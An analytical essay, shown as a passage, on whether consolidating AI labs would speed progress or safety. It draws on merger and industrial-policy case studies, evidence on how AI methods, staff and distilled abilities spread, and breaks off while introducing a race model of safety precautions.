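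These results depend on the customers. If enough of them had been buying their first computer, Intel would have innovated less as a monopolist than it did in competition with AMD, because it would have had less need to persuade existing customers to buy again. Competition also does more for innovation when customers care a lot about quality and little about price.

AI chips are durable too, but the world's stock of them is growing so fast that most buyers are adding chips rather than replacing old ones. Nvidia therefore has less need than Intel did to make its old chips obsolete, and competition probably matters more in keeping it innovating.

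Innovation also depends on how easily companies can copy each other. In the model, two companies innovate more than one when copying is moderately easy. If a company can't copy anything, it stops trying to catch up once it is seven steps behind, and the leader then makes less effort. If copying is very easy, getting ahead is hardly worth the cost.

The study's main weakness is that nobody ever observed Intel without AMD. It also models AMD's absence, which is different from a merger that keeps both companies' engineers. The $12 billion estimate depends on using a long period. AMD's presence made consumers 7.1% better off over the 12 years of data, compared with 4.2% over the longer period, because a monopolist's high prices hurt consumers immediately, while the benefits of its faster innovation take years to accumulate.

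### Hard disks and the number of rivals

Comparing one firm with two is little help in judging whether five would be better than three. The hard disk industry provides evidence on that question because it went from about a dozen global companies to three in 20 years. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) built a structural model of the industry from 1996 to 2016 in which firms make strategic decisions one at a time, in random order.

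"Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics", a study of the hard disk drive industry, found that innovation increases when an industry goes from one firm to a few, but changes little as more rivals are added. The exact pattern varied over time and with how productive the firms were.

As a rule of thumb, competition authorities allow mergers that reduce four firms to three but block any merger once three or fewer firms remain. Igami reports that this rule strikes about the right balance in the simulations. This is a judgement about the best merger policy overall, so it does not show exactly where the plateau begins.

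In a set of slides, Igami (2019) explains why the strictest merger policy may not be the best. A merger weakens competition but can make the merged firm more efficient. The prospect of selling a company also encourages people to start one. Suppose a start-up costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of becoming worth $300 million on its own, a 40% chance of selling itself to a rival for $150 million, and a 40% chance of being worth nothing. On average it is worth 0.2 × 300 + 0.4 × 150 = $120 million, so investors will fund it. If regulators block every sale and the start-up fails whenever it would have been sold, its average value falls to $60 million and nobody starts it.

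The threshold of three is less firm than it sounds, because Igami and Uetake concluded in an earlier draft (2016) that authorities should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain. The industry's last big consolidation, from five makers to three, came in 2012, according to *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021). Regulators' decision to allow it was right by the published rule but wrong by the draft's.

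Lecture notes on *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* list three difficulties: the industry had few firms, it kept changing, and such models can often predict several outcomes from the same starting point. The evidence supports keeping at least three competitors but isn't enough to determine whether a fourth and fifth are worth protecting. That uncertainty applies to AI, where the United States has five leading labs.

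### Defence mergers and a single buyer

American defence companies merged in the 1990s with encouragement from the Pentagon, their main customer. As military budgets shrank after the Cold War, the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, urged contractors' executives to combine at a 1993 dinner that became known as the Last Supper. Four large mergers took effect between 1994 and 1997, including those of Lockheed with Martin Marietta and Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes that the Pentagon's policy caused the consolidation and gives at least as much weight to other trends and choices.

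In 2022 the Defense Department reported that it had 5 aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that deal with it directly, down from 51 in the 1990s. Three sources supplied 90% of its missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022).

The change was smaller when measured by spending. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, calculate that the five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. That spending includes fuel, construction and office services as well as weapons.

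Carril and Duggan divided 4.3 million contract records from 1985 to 2001 into 97 categories of goods and services. The four mergers affected some categories heavily and others hardly at all, so they could compare the two groups. They calculated how much each merger would have raised the Herfindahl index if every company had kept its earlier market share. The actual change in concentration would have been misleading, because a contractor can also gain share by getting better at its job.

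A merger of two companies that each had 10% of a category would raise the index by 200 points. In such a category, the share of money the department awarded without competition, or after only one bid, rose by 7 percentage points. The share in cost-plus contracts, which repay a contractor's costs and add a fee, rose by 5 percentage points. These contracts give the contractor less reason to save money.

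The comparison between categories is essential because the overall share of contract awards that the department opened to competition rose, from 71% in 1990 to 77% in 2000. The totals alone would suggest that consolidation had done no harm. As a check, Carril and Duggan applied their method to a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that the Justice Department had blocked. The results supported their conclusion that the completed mergers had reduced competition.

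Less competition did not measurably raise costs. Spending in the categories that became more concentrated fell relative to the others, and the department had to change or cancel fewer contracts. The costs of large weapons programmes run by merged companies grew no faster than those of other programmes. Carril and Duggan credit the government's power as the main, and sometimes only, buyer, since a contractor that overcharges on one contract may lose the next.

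The contract records show how much the department spent but not how many items it bought. If it paid 20% more per aircraft and bought 20% fewer, its spending would fall by 4%. The large weapons programmes partly fill this gap because they report their costs in detail. But the study ends only four years after the last merger, and a weapons programme can last decades.

A steady price is also weak evidence that suppliers can expand production in an emergency. In January 2023, when the United States was trying to replace weapons it had sent to Ukraine, Defense Department official Halimah Najieb-Locke said that relying on fewer contractors "impacts everybody's ability to ramp production". Thropp (2023), in *Concerns over defense industry consolidations impact on production capability*, reports that antitrust officials shared her concern. These are judgements, not measurements, but they are plausible,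 because a merged company that closes a duplicate factory to save money in peacetime has less spare capacity in a war.

### Chinese shipyards

China's shipbuilding policy first multiplied the number of producers and then tried to reduce it. In 2006 the government made shipbuilding a strategic industry, and within a few years China had overtaken Japan and South Korea to become the largest producer. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) used a structural model and company data from 1998 to 2014 to study 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards.

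China does not publish its subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from how far Chinese yards' costs fell when the policies began, compared where possible with costs in Japan and South Korea. They estimate that subsidies totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half the industry's revenue. They then calculated how much profit Chinese shipbuilders eventually made from each yuan of subsidy.

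| Type of subsidy | Amount (billion yuan) | Profit per yuan if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, such as cheap coastal land for new yards | 431 | 0.32 |
| Production, such as cheap steel and export credit | 156 | 0.50 |
| Investment, such as low-interest loans | 37 | 0.74 |
| All three together | 624 | 0.18 |

Most of the money went to entry subsidies, the least effective type. They attracted small, inefficient yards, which the other two types of subsidy then helped to survive. With subsidies, 143 yards entered the industry, compared with 64 in the simulation without them. The Herfindahl index for Chinese shipbuilding fell from 1,200 in 2004 to less than 500 in 2013, equivalent to going from about 8 equal-sized yards to more than 20.

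China's shipbuilding subsidies raised its share of the world market by 42%. But 70% of the extra output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built, so world output rose by much less than China's. When demand collapsed after the financial crisis, many of the new yards stood idle. Without the subsidies, Chinese yards would have produced 19% more for each unit of capital between 2009 and 2013. China's data centres later went through a similar cycle of subsidised building and idle capacity.

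The government stopped approving new yards in 2009. In 2013 it announced a "White List" of companies that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues simulated a list made up of the most profitable yards. Subsidies for the top 56 would have returned 0.71 yuan of profit per yuan spent, compared with 0.37 if all yards had received them.

Choosing those yards was difficult. Of the 56 companies on the government's list that could be matched to the data, only 31 were among the 56 best in the simulation. State-owned companies made up 65% of the government's choices and 55% of the simulation's. Barwick and colleagues suggest that the officials may have lacked information or given in to pressure from interest groups. A ministry choosing a single national AI champion could make the same mistake.

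Timing mattered about as much as selection. In simulations, each yuan of production and investment subsidies returned 0.38 yuan if the government paid it during the boom and 0.70 yuan if it paid it during the slump. Subsidies return more in a slump because they put idle docks to use, while in a boom yards are already busy and expansion is expensive. The government actually paid out 90% of its subsidies during the boom.

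The number of active Chinese shipyards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. Many of the yards that closed had entered during the boom, so at least some of the consolidation reversed the effects of the earlier policy. The data used to estimate the White List's benefits end just as it took effect, so the estimates come from simulation rather than from the surviving yards' later performance.

A return below one yuan means the subsidies cost more than Chinese shipbuilders gained from them, but the government may have had other aims. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the additional ships lowered freight rates by 6% and increased China's trade by $144 billion a year. They also see some signs that naval shipbuilding benefited. They found no evidence that shipyards learned from each other's output, so shipbuilding is a poor guide to chip manufacturing, where experience does spread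 between companies.

### Sharing research without merging

Companies can also combine some of their research and stay separate in everything else. In 1987, when American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan, 14 of them formed the SEMATECH consortium to improve manufacturing methods. It neither designed nor sold chips. The Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million each, and lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff.

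Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two reasons why chip makers might join Sematech, a research consortium. They might want to fund research that none of them would pay for alone because too much of the benefit would go to other firms. Their total research spending should then rise. Or they might want to stop repeating each other's work, in which case their spending should fall without any loss of knowledge.

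To see which was right, Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the members. They found that membership reduced a company's research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of its sales. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a cut of 1.4% of sales comes to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much work the members had been duplicating. The six paid at most $90 million a year into SEMATECH, and the $300 million saving is what remained after those payments, so they must have cut their own research by between $300 million and $390 million, or $50 million to $65 million each. If each company had been doing all of the consortium's $200 million programme by itself, it could have cut the full $200 million. On these numbers, the joint programme replaced research at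 each company worth only about a quarter to a third of the programme's budget, even though all of them needed to solve similar manufacturing problems.

The $300 million estimate is shaky, however. For *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the published results. One estimate, published as a cut of about 1% of sales, came out at almost zero, though another, a cut of about 1.5%, held up. They also found that 23 of the 71 companies neither designed nor made integrated circuits, so they were poor comparisons.

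Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their results were even less certain. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat. SEMATECH therefore probably did reduce this spending, but the reduction could be much smaller or larger than $300 million.

They also questioned the idea that sharing research must reduce spending. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of basic research before they can spend $50 million on a product that will earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they share the basic research, each pays $30 million for it and makes a $20 million profit. Both products go ahead, and research spending rises even though nobody repeats the basic work.

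The members' payments are better evidence that the consortium was useful, since they rose after government funding ended in 1996. But three companies had left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was giving money to equipment makers instead of developing processes for more advanced chips. Members who disagree with a joint project's direction can leave more easily than a division of a merged company can.

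Nobody has shown that SEMATECH led to better chips. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on members' productivity. The American industry recovered while the consortium was running, but the dollar had also fallen and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition.

### Bell's patents

Bell controlled the American telephone network, made its own equipment, and held patents in many fields. The US government accused it of shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment. A 1956 settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telephones.

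Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents belonging to others. According to AcaWiki's page on the paper, they counted later patents that cited each one as a sign that inventors were building on it. In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that citations to Bell's patents increased by 17%, mostly from young and small companies.

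The lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications, probably because Bell still ran the telephone network and bought equipment from its own subsidiary. A newcomer to telecommunications could use Bell's patents freely but had few potential customers, while companies in other fields needed only the knowledge. Free access to a leading AI lab's methods might similarly do little for developers who can't get chips.

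Citations are an imperfect measure, because an inventor may cite a patent without learning much from it. The settlement also covered existing patents, so the 17% doesn't show how Bell would have behaved if it had expected to give away its future inventions.

### What drove the results

Shipyards, like chip factories, have high fixed costs, which favour larger producers. Barwick and colleagues estimate that without fixed costs, China's shipbuilding subsidies would have returned 0.25 yuan for each yuan spent, rather than 0.18. The remaining loss came largely from attracting inefficient yards, so scale is only part of the case for having fewer yards.

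The effects of a merger also last longer when new companies can't easily enter the market. Three companies tried to break into processors in the 1990s and early 2000s, and none succeeded. In shipbuilding, by contrast, more than 30 new Chinese yards opened each year during the boom, so too much entry was the bigger problem.

Intel could have innovated more without AMD because it needed to outdo its own older chips. Defence mergers did not measurably raise costs, probably because of the Pentagon's power as a buyer. A government could have similar power over a national AI project if it were the only customer, but a private lab with many customers would face no buyer that strong.

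Only the defence case offers much evidence on resilience, and most of that comes from officials' statements.

| Case | Cost | Output | Innovation | Resilience | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel without AMD (simulated) | Prices 50% higher | Customers upgrade less often | 4.2% faster | – | Durable products |
| Hard disks, a dozen makers to three | Weaker competition, possible savings | – | Little change above a few firms | – | Number of remaining rivals |
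| Defence mergers | No significant rise found | – | – | Harder to expand production, officials say | A single main buyer |
| Chinese shipyards, subsidised entry | Ships 4–17% cheaper after 2009, at a high cost in subsidies | China's world share up 42% | No learning between yards found | More idle capacity | Easy entry and fixed costs |
| Chinese shipyards, targeted support (simulated) | Profit per yuan of subsidy rises from 0.37 to 0.71 | – | – | – | Choice of efficient yards |
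| SEMATECH | Members' research spending probably lower | No clear effect on productivity | Unclear | – | Partly overlapping research |
| Bell's patents | Free licences | – | 17% more follow-on work, lasting only outside telecoms | – | Access to knowledge and customers |

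## Why software research does not consolidate like a factory

Chip factories suit consolidation for several reasons. The machines cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so one full factory makes cheaper chips than two half-empty ones. Irwin and Klenow found that engineers learn mainly from their own company's wafers. The machines stay when an engineer resigns. Managers can count the working dies on each wafer, so they soon know whether a change has helped.

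Like factories, AI labs depend on expensive machines and save money by keeping them busy. But their researchers mostly produce knowledge. Any number of labs can use the same training method at once, and the people who understand it can take that knowledge to another job. It is also hard to tell in advance which idea is worth pursuing.

### How fast methods spread

How much a merger adds to what each lab knows depends on how long methods take to spread and how many never do.

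Suppose five equal labs each make one useful discovery a month, all of them different, and each discovery reaches the other four after d months. After t months, one lab knows

t + 4 × (t − d) = 5t − 4d

discoveries, while a merged lab would know 5t. The separate lab is 0.8 × d months behind. If methods take six months to spread, merging all five labs gains 4.8 months, and the lead never grows. But if a quarter of discoveries never leave the lab that made them, each separate lab acquires only four a month, and the merged lab pulls further ahead all the time. Permanent secrets strengthen the case for a merger much more than slow leaks do.

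Many important methods spread beyond the lab that developed them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how this happens through gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a tenth of a speculative figure for o1. The followers had the advantage of knowing that the idea worked.

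Copying still takes time. A lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. Large labs also copy small ones, so copying does not always narrow the gap between them.

A lab can even copy a model's abilities without knowing how its developer produced them, by training its own model on the first model's answers to many questions. This is usually called distillation. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough for this kind of training. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese lab MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

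Analysts disagree about how much distillation helps. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation removes roughly half of this. The 13-month estimate is plausible. If compute and methods together improve 11.3-fold a year, a 16-fold gap equals about 14 months of progress (ln(16) ÷ ln(11.3) years).

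How much distillation contributes is less certain. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, about a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, argues that distillation contributed little and credits the lab's work on data, algorithms and architecture. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one. Leading labs could also block it by keeping their best models private.

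### Staff who can leave

A merger transfers employment contracts, but researchers can resign. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave lose access to the company's data centres but may remember which experiments failed. A team whose project is cancelled after a merger may therefore continue the work elsewhere if it can rent chips.

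Compute also attracts staff, so it can concentrate researchers. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

New American chip controls could strengthen the pull of computing power on researchers. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports a Shanghai investor's worry that talent will follow the computing power out of China. So researchers who change jobs help spread methods while several labs have enough chips to compete, but their moves may reinforce concentration once only one lab has enough.

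### Why ideas are hard to plan

A factory manager can expect a second production line to add its output to that of the first, but improvements to training methods combine less predictably. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute each of several known improvements saved on a small language model. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together saved only 7.9-fold. A research director who combines the separate results of five successful teams on paper could likewise overestimate the total gain.

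Compute efficiency also varies widely within a single company. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from 2022 to 2025. It found that, after adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation is deliberate, because companies design models for different purposes. But it also suggests that common ownership and access to the same internal methods do not guarantee similar results.

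A lab with fewer chips has more reason to try an unusual method that might save compute. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory its models need and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A very large lab may prefer a proven method because a failed training run would cost it much more. But Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced the Transformer (the design behind most current language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage of chips can change what researchers look for, but it doesn't make them more inventive overall.

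### Small data centres and close competitors

In late 2026, China's data centres contrast sharply with its models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and it may reach 141,000 in early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

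Epoch AI worked this out from satellite images. It measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much power the chips could draw, and estimated which chips Huawei had available. It checked its estimates against the size of the electrical substation and backup generators. Chips seem to limit the site more than electricity does. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's for the same power, so a Chinese site with as much power as an American one would have about 40% of the American site's compute.

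Chinese models are much closer to their American competitors. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters are secret, by their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. When GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was the best open-weight model, it was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model with a similar score.

Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from Britain's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. These comparisons generally find the earlier closed models that an open model matches and count the months between their releases.

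| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores, GLM-5.2 (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 3.4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
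| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some developers tune their models to public tests, so 3.4 months is probably too low as a general measure of the gap.

Horinger belongs to Huawei, and Z.ai, a separate company, can use chips elsewhere, so we also can't conclude that a lab can nearly match the frontier with 7% of the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has only 3% of it. According to the Institute for Progress, China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access to chips abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips.

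Research budgets give a fairer comparison. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Z.ai disclosed $216 million for the year to mid-2025, about 4% of that. Yet in October 2026, a Z.ai model scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity test, six to seven months behind the closed models. The budget figures predate the model, and the gap between them may have changed. Still, this is good evidence that a lab with a much smaller research budget can stay within a year of the leaders.

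The lags do not show whether the smaller lab could have made the same progress alone. If the leaders stopped working, their followers would catch up within months but might then advance much more slowly, with nobody to copy. The lags also cover only released models, and a leading lab may use a better one internally.

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI's average gap of four months equaled 8 points on its index. If the leading models had improved half as fast, the same 8 points would have been a gap of about eight months, even though the open models would have been no worse.

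*How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell as low as 2.2 months. If a large share of the important methods had stayed secret, the gap should have grown steadily. Another reason it didn't, Epoch AI suggests, is that the difference in total compute probably hadn't changed much. Methods seem to spread well enough to keep followers close, but not well enough to make up for a lack of chips.

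### Methods that pay only at large scale

A lab can copy a method for almost nothing and still gain little from it. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and at that scale could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, even after adding gains other researchers had reported.

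The rest appears only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the standard design before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended this trend to the size of training runs in 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
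| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help about equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

Although the Transformer has been public since 2017, large labs gained more from it because they had more compute. Methods whose benefits grow with compute are also hard to recognise early, because they may look unimpressive in small tests. A project with more chips can test more ideas at the scale where these benefits show.

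Gundlach and colleagues got the 352-fold figure by extrapolating far beyond any model they trained, and it depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have worked at that size. They did not test the effect of better training data, and their history stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues add that labs may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them. Researchers who expected to have fewer chips might have found methods that work well with less compute.

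Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from real models. They fitted the equation

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The period term measures methods that the whole field shares, the developer term measures a company's own advantage, and the model term covers whatever is left.

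The best score in their data rose from 30.2% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), which raised the left-hand side by about 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. The remaining factors subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

A gain of 0.3 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.79), or about 2.4. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. On these figures, a frontier lab that merges with a rival would gain far more from the rival's chips than from its secrets, at least if the merger greatly increases the lab's compute. Secrets matter more for small models, where some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others.

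These results also have weaknesses. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for the training compute of many closed models, though leaving those models out did not change the main pattern. They also excluded reasoning models, which use a lot of compute while answering. But together with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the results are a strong argument for concentrating compute in large training runs.

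### Experiments and secrecy

A follower that knew exactly what to do could spend nearly all its research compute on the final training run. Denain and Wu tested this idea with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai published before selling shares in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for about 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's.

MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training fits the idea that followers can skip some experiments, but that share falls from 22.6% to about 12% if we exclude an uncertain estimate for the company's video models. Even at the higher figure, more than three-quarters of the money goes to experiments, artificial training data and other preparation. Followers can learn the outline of a method cheaply, but they still spend most of their research budget finding out how to make it work.

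Researchers might reduce that cost by designing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and fitted the equation

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

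The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is σ. If σ is large, a lab uses much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper. If σ is zero, the lab needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, so adding more of only one doesn't help.

Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halves, a lab uses about six times as much for each member of staff, which suggests that chips and people are good substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading model instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would mean researchers cannot make up for a shortage of large experiments at all.

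The second estimate implies that a merger can leave each researcher with fewer near-frontier experiments. Suppose five equal labs merge and train a model with five times the compute. Their combined research compute is also five times as large, but so is the compute each near-frontier experiment needs. The merged lab can therefore run only as many of these experiments as one lab could before, shared among five times as many researchers. To give each researcher more of them, it would have to train a smaller model than its compute allows.

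Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how research compute varied, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They were therefore also assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they warn could make the second result badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

Secrecy makes the shortage of experiments worse, because when labs hide their results, especially their failures, more labs pay to run the same tests. Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling laws for ordinary training in 2022, but Cunningham and colleagues note that those for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. In 2026, Meta, once the leading American advocate of open-weight models, was reportedly planning a closed release of its next model.

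*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that secrecy could slow followers considerably, but that they would eventually catch up as long as some progress remained shared. A merger would end secrecy between the merged labs. Labs could get part of the same benefit by publishing failed experiments, but they have little reason to while their rivals also spend money on the same failures.

### When researchers run on chips

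Software research is easier to consolidate when AI systems do it, because the amount of labour then depends on chips. The owner of the chips can run as many copies of a system as the hardware allows, and the copies can't resign to join a competitor.

Labs have already begun to use chips this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, and in April its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time.

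Cunningham and colleagues describe the amount of AI research labour as

AI labour = C^γ × K

where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C is the model's capability and γ measures how much capability is worth compared with extra copies. Earlier research implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 if C is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each additional point on the index then makes the same chips worth 16 to 35% more research labour.

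At that rate, the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 would multiply the labour from each chip by 3.3 to 11. A lab with the better model and ten times the chips would have 33 to 110 times as much AI labour as a competitor using an open-weight model. Some of that labour would overlap, so with the exponent of 0.4 that *GATE* uses for software research, the larger lab would find new ideas about four to seven times as fast. These figures are very rough because the estimates of γ come from older models and different tasks, but they show how a four-month lead could become much more important.

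Human researchers still limit software research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of required tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology increases the AI labour each chip supplies and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even unlimited AI labour can make the whole job at most ten times faster. As that share shrinks, a lab loses less when its staff leave, and its chips matter more.

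Progress may also come in spurts, because AI improves some parts of training much faster than others. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one it can't. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for the first process, the run would still need half the original compute, so efficiency would only double. One lab could get that doubling first, but its rivals could catch up while it waited for a human idea to improve the second process.

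Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional index point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably too optimistic. But the researchers also find that the effect of each point has been rising, so it may soon reach 15%.

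Automated research is the strongest reason to expect software development to consolidate more like a factory in future. The lab with the most chips would have an advantage whether or not automated researchers can replace experiments with careful thought, because it could run the most researchers or the most experiments. Open-weight models give other labs automated researchers, but not the chips to run them on, and the leading labs could widen the gap by keeping their best models for internal use.

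### What gains most and least

Large training runs gain most from consolidation because they need many chips at once, and some methods reach their full value only at that scale. Five labs that each have a fifth of the chips cannot train the model that one lab with all of them could, even if they share every method they know.

Computing infrastructure benefits from consolidation for the same reasons factories do. One operator can spread the cost of power connections, networks and maintenance over more chips and keep the chips busier. But the labs that use a data centre do not need to merge to get these benefits. Anthropic, for example, gets the benefits of a very large site by renting Colossus 1.

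Serving users is more efficient at larger scale because demand fluctuates. Suppose each of five labs needs 100,000 chips on average and keeps another 30,000 for busy moments. If the labs' busy moments are unrelated, a shared fleet needs a reserve of √5 × 30,000, or about 67,000 chips, instead of 150,000. The total falls from 650,000 to 567,000, a saving of 13%. The real saving would be smaller, since many users are busy at the same hours of the day.

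Early research gains much less from consolidation than a factory does. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and a single director may reject an idea that another lab would have tried. Separate labs face more difficulty later, when a promising method needs a large and expensive test, but they could share a cluster for those tests without putting their research under one manager.

Criticism probably gains least from consolidation, because its value depends on people who are free to disagree. Some of it also needs surprisingly little compute. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at a university, used models of no more than 29 million parameters to cast serious doubt on an assumption behind many forecasts, that methods improve at a steady rate regardless of model size.

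## Fewer competitors and the pressure to neglect safety

Rival labs can expose each other's mistakes, but a lab that stops for three months to fix one may lose its lead. Race pressure is the incentive to spend less time or effort on safety because a rival may reach the same goal first. The main safety argument for consolidation is that mergers reduce this pressure by leaving fewer rivals. Mathematical models of races support that argument only under some conditions, and labs' behaviour only partly matches the models.

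### A race that the fastest team wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known model. In it, n teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it. The other teams each get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

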